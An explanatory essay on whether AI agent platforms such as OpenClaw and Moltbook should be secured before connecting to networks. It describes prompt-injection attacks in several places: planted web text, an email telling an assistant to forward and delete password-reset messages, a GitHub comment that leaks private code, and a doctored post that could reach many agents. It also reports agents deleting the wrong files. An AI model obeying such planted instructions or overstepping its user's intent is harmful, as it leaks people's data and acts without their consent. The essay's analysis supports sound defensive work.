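# Should AI agent platforms be secured and openly governed before they get network access?

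## What agent platforms are and what network access adds

An AI agent platform is software that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, take actions as well as answer questions. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The platform connects it to tools, memory and accounts and runs it in a loop. At each step, the platform carries out the action specified in the model's output, such as running a command or searching a mailbox, and feeds the result back to the model. Network access is the agent's ability to send and receive data beyond the machine it runs on, ranging from one approved address to the whole internet.

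In the first months of 2026, people connected very large numbers of such agents, most visibly through OpenClaw, an open-source platform, and Moltbook, a forum where agents post. Safe default settings, vetted extensions and reliable records came later or are still optional, and people still disagree about whether they should have come first.

### One request through OpenClaw

OpenClaw's users talk to it through an ordinary chat app and give it errands. In an example from the version 2.0 announcement, your brother messages to ask which iPad you bought for your father, and you tell the agent to find the answer and send it to him.

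Your instruction first reaches the Gateway, a program that runs all the time on your computer and holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat services. By default, the Gateway listens only on the local machine. According to OpenClaw's architecture notes, a new device needs approval before it can connect from elsewhere. OpenClaw wrote in an August 2026 account of the design for companies that unknown senders get a pairing code but no access to the agent.

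The Gateway then starts a run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. During context assembly, the software builds one long prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, text about the available skills, standing notes and the conversation so far. The model has no access to your history or to any tool unless the prompt describes it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* treats this as the most consequential engineering decision in such a system. The software then sends the prompt to the model's provider in an ordinary network request.

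The model returns either text for you or a tool call, which is structured output naming a tool and its parameters. For the iPad errand, the call would probably be a mail search. The model only outputs the call. OpenClaw's runtime checks it against any rules you have set, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. With the receipt now in the prompt, the model outputs another tool call to message your brother, and then a closing line for you. A run may repeat this loop many times (the default time limit is 48 hours).

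Some tools run shell commands, which can do anything on a computer that its user can do by typing. As of August 2026, these commands ran by default directly on the Gateway's machine, without the user's approval. OpenClaw discloses this in its documentation, which describes the default installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it).

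Finally, the software saves the transcript and writes facts worth keeping to plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a file called MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of each session, and dated daily notes for everything else. The model retains only what these files hold between sessions, so a note saved on Monday can affect what the agent does on Friday. OpenClaw tracks where each note came from and keeps material from untrusted sources out of long-term memory. The same documentation warns that memory does not enforce policy. A note such as "ask me before sending anything" is more text in the prompt, and the model may or may not act on it.

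### Skills, accounts and the model in the cloud

An agent starts with general tools but little guidance on using them for a given job, which skills provide. OpenClaw's *Creating skills* defines a skill as a directory containing a file named SKILL.md, with some metadata and written instructions on how and when the agent should use its tools. Many skills also include code. Users can write their own or install other people's from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* says each listing records the skill's owner, published versions, download figures and security scan status. Anyone with a sufficiently old account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can publish, though OpenClaw runs automated checks on uploads. Installing someone else's skill therefore puts a stranger's instructions into the prompt, and this time the model is supposed to follow them.

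The agent also needs your credentials to search your mail or post in your name, so its messages usually appear to come from you. OpenClaw can hide a password from the model and insert it at the network boundary. This protects against leaked passwords but does less against misuse, because an agent that can already send mail from your account can send the wrong mail without seeing the password.

For most users, the model runs on someone else's hardware. Setup in version 2.0 starts from what the user already has, which can be a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a key to a vendor's service, or a model stored on the machine. With a subscription or a key, the prompt, including the receipt, goes to the vendor's data centre. The project's motto, "Your agent, your machine, your rules", therefore describes the model less well than it describes the Gateway and the files. This is a complication for anyone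 drawn to OpenClaw by local-first ideals, meaning that software and data stay on the user's own hardware.

An agent ecosystem consists of a platform, its extensions, registries, connected services and forums, and the other agents the platform interacts with. Much of the disagreement about security concerns the ecosystem as a whole, which no single developer controls.

### How OpenClaw and Moltbook came about

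Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic, which makes Claude, complained about the trademark. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because he had never much liked the sound of Moltbot. By 2 March, about 247,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is similar to bookmarking it.

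In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote on his site, steipete, that he wanted OpenClaw to stay open source and was working on turning it into a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July, according to Red Hat, a software company and founding member. It is an American non-profit with more than thirty partner organisations, and it describes itself as neutral ground for every model and laboratory. According to OpenClaw's launch statement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger therefore has the final say on the platform's design while working for OpenAI, a major donor to the Foundation whose models compete with others for a place on the platform. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent. The launch statement also reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week but doesn't define the term, so the figure can't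 safely be read as a number of users.

Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 and had 933 contributors. It made installation much simpler and let several people share a session with one agent. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, stayed off by default.

Moltbook is newer than OpenClaw, and most of its agents run on it. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Schlicht said that the agents check the site about every half hour. Meta bought it in March, a few weeks after security researchers found its database open to outsiders. Giordano De Marzo, Andres Marin and David Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They found that activity and popularity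 were about as unequally distributed as on human forums, and that attention to a post faded in a similar way. In June, Moltbook reported 2.9 million registered agents and listed about 207,000 of them as verified by a human, so the registration figure is evidently a poor guide to how many agents are active. Even by the smaller counts, agents on Moltbook routinely read text from other agents whose operators they cannot identify, and they do so on a new scale.

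### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Suppose you ask an agent to summarise a web page about baking bread, and the baker has added a line in small print asking any AI that reads the page to finish with a rhyme about lobsters. If your agent adds the rhyme, no harm is done, but the baker has made it do something you didn't ask for, without needing a password or access to your computer.

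The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains why this happens in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. But the user's request, the web page and the platform's rules all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so it cannot reliably tell whose instructions count. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people try to get a model to produce something its vendor forbids. He observes that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the problem because a successful jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, even though a successful injection can let an attacker steal the user's data.

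That requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The iPad errand meets all three conditions because your mailbox is private, anyone can send text to it, and the agent can send messages. Willison's example is a friendly email asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a given address and then delete them from the inbox.

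This kind of theft requires an agent that holds private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send data out. An agent without private data has nothing for an attacker to steal. If it can't send anything, an attacker may be able to confuse it but can't collect the data. If it reads only what its owner wrote, it can still make mistakes, but no outsider can direct them. Useful tasks tend to require all three conditions, though, and users create this combination themselves as they add convenient tools one at a time.

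Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from 2023 to 2025, among them ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Most of these cases were researchers' demonstrations, which showed that the attack worked on real products but gave little evidence of how often criminals used it. Almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This restricted what the agent could send but left the model about as easy to manipulate as before. Willison scorned filters sold as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the text and trying again.

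His estimate that a model would stand a "very good chance" of obeying a planted instruction described the models of mid-2025 and shouldn't be applied to newer ones without testing them. The structural part of his argument should stay valid longer, since it only requires models to obey such instructions occasionally. However, the trifecta covers only data theft. A stranger's instructions can lead an agent to delete files or buy things if it reads untrusted text and has the power to act, even if it has no private data or hidden way to send data out.

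### Degrees of network access

An agent can have levels of network access between fully offline and fully online, and each level changes both who can influence the agent and what can leave the machine. People often overlook these levels when they argue about connecting agents.

| Network access | What can reach the agent | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files and text already on the machine | Nothing |
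| A few approved addresses | Replies from those services | Data sent to those services |
| Reading the web | Text from anyone who can publish a page | Anything that fits into a web request |
| Acting on accounts | Mail, documents and messages in those accounts | Messages, posts, purchases and deletions in the user's name |
| Accepting messages from strangers | Text that anyone addresses to the agent | Replies, plus whatever its other access allows |

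An agent can leak private data just by reading the web. To fetch a page or load an image, it sends out an address, and an attacker who controls which address it requests can have private data written into that address. Limiting the agent to a short list of approved addresses is safer, but how much safer depends on what those services let people do. Willison describes an attack on a tool that connected agents to GitHub. A public comment contained the attacker's instruction, the private code was in the same user's account, and the agent leaked the data through a proposed code change that outsiders could see. The attack needed access to only one address, which most programmers would approve without a thought.

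The steps are also hard to separate in practice. OpenClaw's pairing codes keep strangers out of the chat window, but an agent that reads your inbox still takes in text from strangers. To address this, OpenClaw offers a separate session with restricted tools for reading incoming mail. Different parts of one installation can also be at different steps. OpenClaw's standard sandbox container has no network access, while the Gateway beside it connects to the chat services and usually to a model vendor. It is therefore better to ask what each component can reach than whether the agent as a whole has network access. It also matters whether an egress control, a rule enforced outside the model on where data may go, restricts each connection.

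### Four controls and three questions

Proposals for making connected agents safer repeatedly include the same four controls. Sandboxing confines the agent's code to an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach. Permission scoping gives the agent only the tools, data and credentials that a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An audit trail records what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Disclosure of human involvement tells people who interact with an agent's account who operates it and whether a given post came from a person or a model. Sandboxing and permission scoping reduce the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Audit trails and disclosure help people find out afterwards what happened and who is responsible, but they don't reduce the blast radius.

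People debating these controls often conflate three questions: what developers should build in, what they should make public, and whether either should be a condition of connection. Supporters of a security-first architecture want the limits on an agent in place, and switched on by default, before anyone connects it. Transparent governance means public rules on who controls a platform, what it permits, how extensions are vetted and how incidents are reported. If either were a condition of connection, an agent without it would stay offline.

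A platform can be open about its security without being secure. OpenClaw publishes its code and hundreds of security advisories, and it discloses, first in its list of things it does not claim, that sandboxing and command approvals are off by default. A careful reader can learn precisely how exposed a fresh installation is, but the disclosure doesn't reduce that exposure. A commercial vendor could do the reverse, locking every agent into a tight container while publishing nothing about who decides what it may do. Someone could also want both protections but oppose requiring them, if only because a requirement needs someone able to refuse the connection, and OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and run the software.

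## Four answers to whether security must come first

Nobody could refuse OpenClaw a connection in January 2026, so the first arguments about it were advice to users. On 28 January, the day Moltbook opened, Chang, Narajala and Habler wrote on the blog of the network equipment maker Cisco that OpenClaw was groundbreaking in what it could do and "an absolute nightmare" for security. Two days later, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) picked OpenClaw as the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", but he did not pursue the point and went on to describe what people were doing with it.

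Agents are both useful and dangerous, and people have drawn four conclusions from this. Some want limits built before anyone connects an agent. Steinberger and the OpenClaw Foundation want users to be free to connect agents if they know the risks, while developers harden the software in public. Anthropic widens its agents' access in steps, within boundaries enforced outside the model. Other critics would keep agents away from certain data or powers no matter how good the boundaries become. These positions overlap, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has argued for two of them.

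### Secure and govern first

Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that patching individual flaws, as developers do with ordinary software, isn't enough for agents, because the risk comes from a combination of properties. An agent like OpenClaw reads material from untrusted sources, works without waiting for approval, accepts extensions, and has access to files, credentials and the operating system. They call these properties "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing". A web browser reads untrusted pages, but it doesn't run shell commands it finds there. A nightly backup program has wide access and works unattended, but it takes no instructions from the files it copies. In an agent, a sentence on a web page can turn into a command, and closing one route by which this happens leaves the others open.

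Defences against attackers also do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. Li and colleagues use the term "harmful misoperation" for cases where an agent with the user's full privileges misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files or writes to the wrong person. They list OpenClaw beside thirty similar projects, in languages from Python to Zig, because they think the problem affects a whole class of software. They propose building isolation, limited authority, control of extensions and auditing into the architecture. OpenClaw offered some protection in January, but Chang and colleagues objected that "Security for OpenClaw is an option, but it is not built in", which meant that it protected only users who knew enough to switch it on.

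The other half of the case concerns people who never chose to run an agent. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Marcus tells readers not to use OpenClaw, or even a friend's computer that has it installed, because any password they type there might be exposed. He quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who points out that these agents operate as their users. iPhone apps are isolated from one another, but an agent with its user's logins isn't confined by that isolation. Chang and colleagues worry about employers, whose staff may bring agents into the office without telling anyone.

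Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account of how a compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, passed developers' authority to a second agent they had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". Roytburg (2026) explains in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that a single post planted on Moltbook could reach a great many agents, many with access to their users' files and passwords.

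The argument is that the danger comes from the design, so patches won't remove it, and that much of the harm can fall on people who haven't agreed to it and can't change the settings on someone else's machine. The limits therefore have to be in place and switched on before the agent connects.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, went from admiring Moltbook to calling it a dumpster fire. Roytburg reports that Karpathy tried the system only in an isolated computing environment, said "even then I was scared", and advised people not to run it on their own computers. One expert's caution doesn't show how often harm occurs, but Karpathy wanted far more isolation than a default installation provides even though he was enthusiastic about the technology.

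Willison's comparison suggests that a few months without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after NASA had flown repeatedly with seals its engineers knew to be faulty, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Likewise, agents may go unharmed for a long time only because few attackers have tried to harm them.

None of these writers quite says that every agent should have stayed offline. Li and colleagues say that safer deployment depends on their principles, and present a framework without empirical validation. Karpathy and Marcus were advising individual users. Anyone who argues from "insecure by default" to "should not have been connected" must also believe that waiting would have done more good than harm.

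That is hard to establish, because the research agenda in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* is largely a list of unsolved problems. Researchers don't yet know how to turn an ambiguous request into a narrow set of permissions, how to vet extensions without making them impractical, or when an agent should stop and ask a person. If platforms had had to solve all this first, useful agents might have stayed offline for years. A defender can reply that some protections need no new research. Li and colleagues describe NanoClaw and Autobot, two of the projects they list, as sandboxed. This reply seems right about isolation, which OpenClaw could also have switched on. It is much weaker on permissions and extensions, because nobody has a finished method that platforms could be required to use.

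Cisco's critics also question its motives. Under the Cisco post, a reader shared a verdict from their own OpenClaw agent, which rated the criticism mostly fair but added that Cisco was "also selling their own AI security tools". The commercial interest is real, but academics at Hainan University, whose paper includes no such product, reached much the same diagnosis. Cisco later released DefenseClaw, an open-source layer for governing OpenClaw, which suggests that at least some security can come afterwards for the people who install it.

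### Connect, state the risks and harden in the open

Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project and acknowledges that security was not a top priority, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*. He still defends connecting early. On the OpenClaw blog, he concedes that nothing with an agent's powers is safe by default, but argues that "open is how we get to safe at all" and that working in public made OpenClaw safer sooner.

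One premise is that users own their agents and the machines they run on. The OpenClaw Foundation compares a personal agent to a laptop that you carry and control, and contrasts it with AI "locked in someone else's cloud, answering to someone else's interests". Its motto is "your agent, your machine, your rules". A 15 May post on the OpenClaw blog applies this premise to plugins, the add-ons that extend the software. The post's argument is that people will keep installing plugins from GitHub, private registries and files sent to them, and that the project shouldn't "pretend users do not own their own machines". The developers would rather make the safe option more attractive. They scan what people publish on ClawHub and want its installer to refuse any release marked as malicious, but they still let users install plugins from elsewhere.

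This kind of freedom requires candour about the risks, and the project has often been candid. One maintainer, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who don't know how to use a command line. The May post does not promise risk-free agents and says that "Anyone promising that is selling something, or has not shipped enough yet".

The next premise is that real use reveals flaws that designers miss. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, people filed 1,309 security advisories against OpenClaw, or about twelve a day. Steinberger reports that the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 advisories marked critical, it closed 95 as invalid. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from around the same time, he adds that a severity score can mislead even when the flaw is real. His example is a flaw with the maximum score that affected a reduced-permission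 setup which, he says, hardly anyone used.

OpenClaw's maintainers also have an answer to the criticism that they patch flaws one at a time. After fixing a flaw, they can write a rule that searches the rest of the code for the same kind of mistake and checks new contributions for it. They had 148 such rules by mid-May. Publicity also brought help, including engineers from NVIDIA and full-time maintainers from Tencent.

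These figures show that many people examined the code and that the maintainers responded. They also show that users had been running software with hundreds of real flaws, though some were minor or confined to rare configurations. The count of invalid reports is harder to interpret, because the maintainers judge reports against a trust model they wrote. Steinberger mocks reports that argue "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, in which an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine). Under OpenClaw's trust model, running commands is the product's purpose. But Li and colleagues object to the trust model itself. Closing reports under that model doesn't answer their objection, because a rule that finds coding mistakes won't find a dangerous combination of features that all work as intended.

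The remaining premise is that gatekeeping favours large vendors. Steinberger says in his talk that start-ups struggle to get official integrations with services such as Gmail, whereas an agent that works through its user's existing access doesn't need one. Mandatory vetting would bring back a similar barrier. A large company can pay a department to get its product approved, but a programmer with a weekend project probably can't. Had vetting been required, OpenClaw might never have reached the public.

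Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, doubts that openness does much to reduce concentrated power. Whittaker (2026) argues in *Open Source* that open AI leaves the big companies with their data, computing infrastructure, distribution networks and power to set standards. She is talking mainly about open models, whereas OpenClaw's code is open in the older and stricter sense that she defends, since anyone can inspect and change it. But most OpenClaw users send their prompts to a large vendor's model, and the Foundation's sponsors include OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent. Users who dislike one vendor can switch to another and keep their files and settings, which is a real benefit but doesn't make the companies less powerful.

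A more serious weakness of the ownership premise is that you can accept a risk to your own files, but not on behalf of the people whose letters are in your mailbox. Steinberger answers that OpenClaw serves one trusted person per agent, and that groups should use separate agents and credentials and turn on sandboxing. He makes this point against *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers had given the agents broad access and disabled the guardrails, so the results don't describe a normal installation. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't help someone who only wrote to an agent's owner. Owning a machine also doesn't make everything on it trustworthy. Trend Micro, a security company, advises against implicitly trusting any component or skill, even in an environment the user controls.

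Candour also works only if the warning reaches the people who need it. Shadow's warning was addressed to people who can't use a command line, and version 2.0 then made OpenClaw easier for them to install while leaving the sandbox off. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, describes how access to the project's public Discord bot originally depended on one sentence in its prompt. The project has changed a lot since then. OpenClaw now tells companies that an agent's architecture determines what it can do long before any policy determines what it is allowed to do, which is close to what Li and colleagues say.

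Companies seem to have pushed OpenClaw towards stronger security. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, reports that IT departments in most organisations ban such platforms by default, and that organisations want a stronger common standard for security and governance before they adopt agents fully. In September the Foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, promising hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. So openness was probably not the only thing that made OpenClaw safer. Organisations that could refuse it network access did so, and the project began building what they asked for, but people at home have no IT department to refuse for them.

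### Connect by degrees inside enforced limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which five of the company's staff published in May 2026, treats the question as one of managing risk. The risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. If p is the chance of a serious failure over some period and B is the blast radius, the expected damage is at most

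p × B.

An agent's expected damage is at most p × B, where p is the chance that it fails and B is the most damage a failure could do. Most failures would do less. Better training and safeguards reduce p, while new abilities and wider access increase B. Suppose improvements to a model cut p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and in the same year the owner moves the agent from a single project folder to accounts worth a hundred times as much. The agent is now ten times less likely to fail, but the ceiling on its expected damage has risen tenfold.

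Anthropic prefers to cap B because nobody can reduce p to zero. In a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. An attacker can therefore make p at least fifty times larger by persisting. Some limits on B don't depend on the model's behaviour. If a password never enters the sandbox, no attacker, careless user or model error can make the agent leak it from there.

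The same reasoning explains why Anthropic puts less trust in asking the user for permission. Claude Code, its programming agent, at first asked before most consequential actions, and users approved about 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

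Keeping an agent offline also forgoes its benefits, and that loss grows as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team. If the worst damage an agent could do is tolerable, the benefits can justify access that would otherwise look reckless. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. The company says it would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier. On this view, an agent may connect before it is fully secure, provided that the worst it could do is acceptable at each step.

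This leads Anthropic to a different policy from that of OpenClaw, whose maintainer told people without technical skills to stay away. Anthropic matches the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a shell command, so they get a sandbox and some say over exceptions. Claude Cowork, which offers help with office work to much the same people OpenClaw's maintainer warned off, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen and any services the user connects.

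Weighing the risks and benefits sometimes favours withholding a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too great, though it expected to release similar models more widely as defences improved. In June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

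A ceiling is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of where it is, and Anthropic's own evidence shows that they can misjudge it. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could get Claude Cowork to send a user's documents to an attacker through an address Anthropic had approved. The sandbox worked as designed, so B was larger than the designers believed when they decided to deploy. Anthropic replies that the old, widely tested components held, that the failures were in parts it had built itself, and that it closed this route by tightening the rule on what may pass. That is a good reason to use standard components, but B is still as much an estimate as p.

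A cap on each agent is also a poor guide to what many agents could do at once. Suppose a thousand agents each have the same p and B. The expected damage is at most 1,000 × p × B however correlated their failures are, but the chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on that correlation. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is p^1000, which is practically zero. If they run the same model and read the same planted post, it could be close to p. Anthropic lists trust between agents among the problems it expects to grow. On Moltbook, large numbers of agents were reading each other's posts from the first week.

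Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. It measures the risk, sets the limits and earns money from the result. It has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can check the barrier, but it gives no figure for the largest acceptable blast radius. It does call for shared benchmarks and for vendors to test one another's products, which would leave less to its own judgement.

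### Withhold some access whatever the architecture

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in 2025, nine months before OpenClaw appeared. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths a programmer wrote, picks tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise".

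They reached this view by collecting descriptions of agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports and sorting the claimed benefits and harms by the value at stake, such as accuracy, privacy or safety. In their analysis, some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow with autonomy because errors cascade from one step to the next. For example, a hijacked agent might leak confidential data, which the attacker could then use to damage the victim's reputation and find further targets. They conclude that developers should keep some human control over agents rather than make them fully autonomous.

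The method shows plausible ways for risk to grow, but it doesn't measure how fast risk grows or whether benefits grow as fast. Mitchell and colleagues also find that an agent becomes more helpful as it needs less guidance, and they mention an agent that could help a blind person navigate busy staircases. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement that the last step up in autonomy adds more risk than benefit.

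The answer also depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues' ranking puts any agent that writes and runs code at the top, which would include OpenClaw and Claude Code. Their written definition covers only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints", which arguably excludes an agent that writes code inside a locked container with no network access. Under the written definition, they and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether the constraints will hold. Under the ranking, companies have already built and sold what the paper says they shouldn't develop. The risks are no smaller in that case, but the argument for restraint becomes a demand to withdraw products that people use every day.

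Whittaker's argument is about data, and it applies even to an agent with little autonomy. To run an errand that involves paying for something, checking a calendar and telling some friends, an agent needs access to all those services. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying that this requires "something that looks like root permission", the unlimited access of a computer's administrator. End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but an agent on a device can read the text before encryption or after decryption, as The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* explains. The message is then no longer private between sender and recipient, even though the encryption itself is unbroken.

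In *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she says that "access is an attack vector", which shows a limit of capping the blast radius. For a journalist's source, the leak of one conversation may be the worst thing that can happen. An agent that can read that conversation and send anything out can leak it, so restricting the agent's access to everything else doesn't help the source.

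Whittaker's remedies are less sweeping than her warnings. According to Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, she wants open implementations, rigorous security engineering, and a way for developers to opt their apps out of access by agents. An opt-out would let Signal block an agent from reading messages even if the phone's owner wanted to allow it, which conflicts directly with "your machine, your rules". Signal could reply that a conversation has at least two parties and that the owner of one phone can't consent for the other person. The owner could answer that recipients can already copy or photograph messages. Both points have force, but an agent with standing access exposes every conversation at once, and the other party has no way of knowing.

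She argues partly that people would give up little. She calls the benefits "yawn-inducing conveniences" and says that nobody wants AI in a messaging app. Nolan describes demand as mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries, and Anthropic's account of its own developers suggests that agents can be much more useful than that at work. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replies that its AI features start only when users choose them and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. That reply addresses her complaint about assistants inside an app, but not the one about agents in the operating system, which would sit beneath every app on the phone.

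Whittaker also objects that large language models are too big to run on a phone, so private text has to be sent to a server. Smaller models could weaken that objection over time, but an agent that runs entirely on the device can still follow a planted instruction.

Marcus goes further. In an essay adapted from his January post, he writes that he seriously doubts language models will ever provide the foundation that agents need. If he is right, waiting for a secure design built on today's kind of model means waiting indefinitely, so requiring security first would in practice keep agent platforms offline.

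### What the four positions disagree about

All four sides agree on much of the engineering. Steinberger recommends sandboxing any agent in a group chat and limiting the secrets it can access, and Li and colleagues, Anthropic and Whittaker would be unlikely to object. The four sides disagree about whether such measures should be on by default, who may turn them off, and whether they are ever enough.

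Some of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether enforced limits hold against people trying to get round them. If they do, Anthropic's approach looks strong and the broad version of the case against autonomy becomes much weaker. If they keep failing in places their designers hadn't considered, the case for withholding access gets stronger. Another question is whether a public project finds and fixes flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Steinberger's statistics count reports, not victims, so they can't settle this. A third is whether models will remain easy to manipulate. Steinberger says stronger models have become better at handling isolated web pages and emails when the software labels them as untrusted, but that repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent still gives attackers openings. Marcus expects the weakness to last as long as the technology does.

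The share of the harm that falls on outsiders is perhaps the most important of these facts, but writers on every side mostly argue from examples. If nearly all the harm falls on people who installed an agent after reading a clear warning, the case for letting them take the risk is hard to rebut. If much of it falls on correspondents, employers and strangers, those people haven't consented, and better warnings to the owner won't change that.

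The two sides would still disagree on other points even if they agreed on all the facts. People who want security first think that whoever connects an agent should have to show that it is safe enough, while Steinberger's side expects critics to show a realistic danger in a normal installation. They also have different fears. Someone who expects a few large companies to end up controlling any permission system may prefer more accidents to that outcome, while someone whose data has leaked through another person's agent may not.

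Anthropic and Whittaker also differ on whether risks and benefits can be weighed on a single scale. The formula p × B puts a private conversation and an hour of saved work on the same scale, so enough saved hours can outweigh the risk to the conversation. Anthropic reasons this way when it weighs damage against what would be lost by not deploying. Whittaker treats private communication as a human right, and she thinks no amount of convenience is a fair exchange for putting it at risk.

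## What went wrong when agents were connected before they were secured

The case for security first rests on the prediction that if people connect agents early, some of them will come to harm that earlier safeguards would have prevented. OpenClaw and Moltbook are a good test of this because both became popular within days in January 2026 and researchers spent the following months examining them. The researchers mostly found exposure, meaning that a stranger could have read, changed or taken something. Actual losses of money, data, privacy or time are much harder to find in the published accounts.

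### The Moltbook database

On 31 January, three days after Moltbook opened, 404 Media reported that a misconfiguration let anyone take control of the site's agents and post whatever they liked. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the fault, and researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found it independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the fullest account.

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. Sites that use Supabase can safely send a key to every visitor's browser, as long as the developer sets database rules for who may read or change each row. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key from the page's code could read and change everything. Schlicht had said publicly that he wrote none of the code and that AI had built the site from his design.

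The database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The tokens made up the biggest number in the headlines but were a fairly mild part of the problem. Each let its holder post and send messages as one agent on Moltbook, but didn't give access to the owner's mailbox or computer. Some of the private conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense. The researchers also changed a post to show that outsiders could edit them. An attacker could have added instructions to posts that thousands of agents were about to read, turning a common web fault into large-scale prompt injection.

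Wiz reported the fault to Moltbook's maintainer at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last of four rounds of fixes was in place at 01:00, just under three hours later. The first fix closed the tables with the tokens and the owners' details, and the second closed the private messages, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44. Six minutes after that, the researchers found another 29,631 email addresses, from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), O'Reilly had offered Schlicht help and then heard nothing for a day, although two database commands would have fixed the fault.

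Ordinary web security would have kept the database closed, but sandboxing the agents would not have, because the tokens were on Moltbook's servers rather than the agents' machines. Controls on the agents could still have limited the consequences. An agent that has no access to its OpenAI key can't paste it into a message, and an agent with few permissions can do little damage if it follows instructions in a doctored post.

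Nobody has shown that an attacker used the hole, but that is weak evidence that none did. The database may have been open for as long as four days, and Tech Newsday points out that nobody can tell which posts from that time came from agents and which from intruders. The researchers deleted the data they had accessed, and Moltbook reset the agents' keys.

### Control panels on the open internet

OpenClaw users can talk to their agent and change its settings through a web page called the control panel. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that a security researcher had found hundreds of these panels on the public internet by 25 January. The researcher used them to reach the credentials for various connected applications. The researcher also typed instructions into the chat window that got the agent to use its skills in a way that led to full control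 of the container it ran in.

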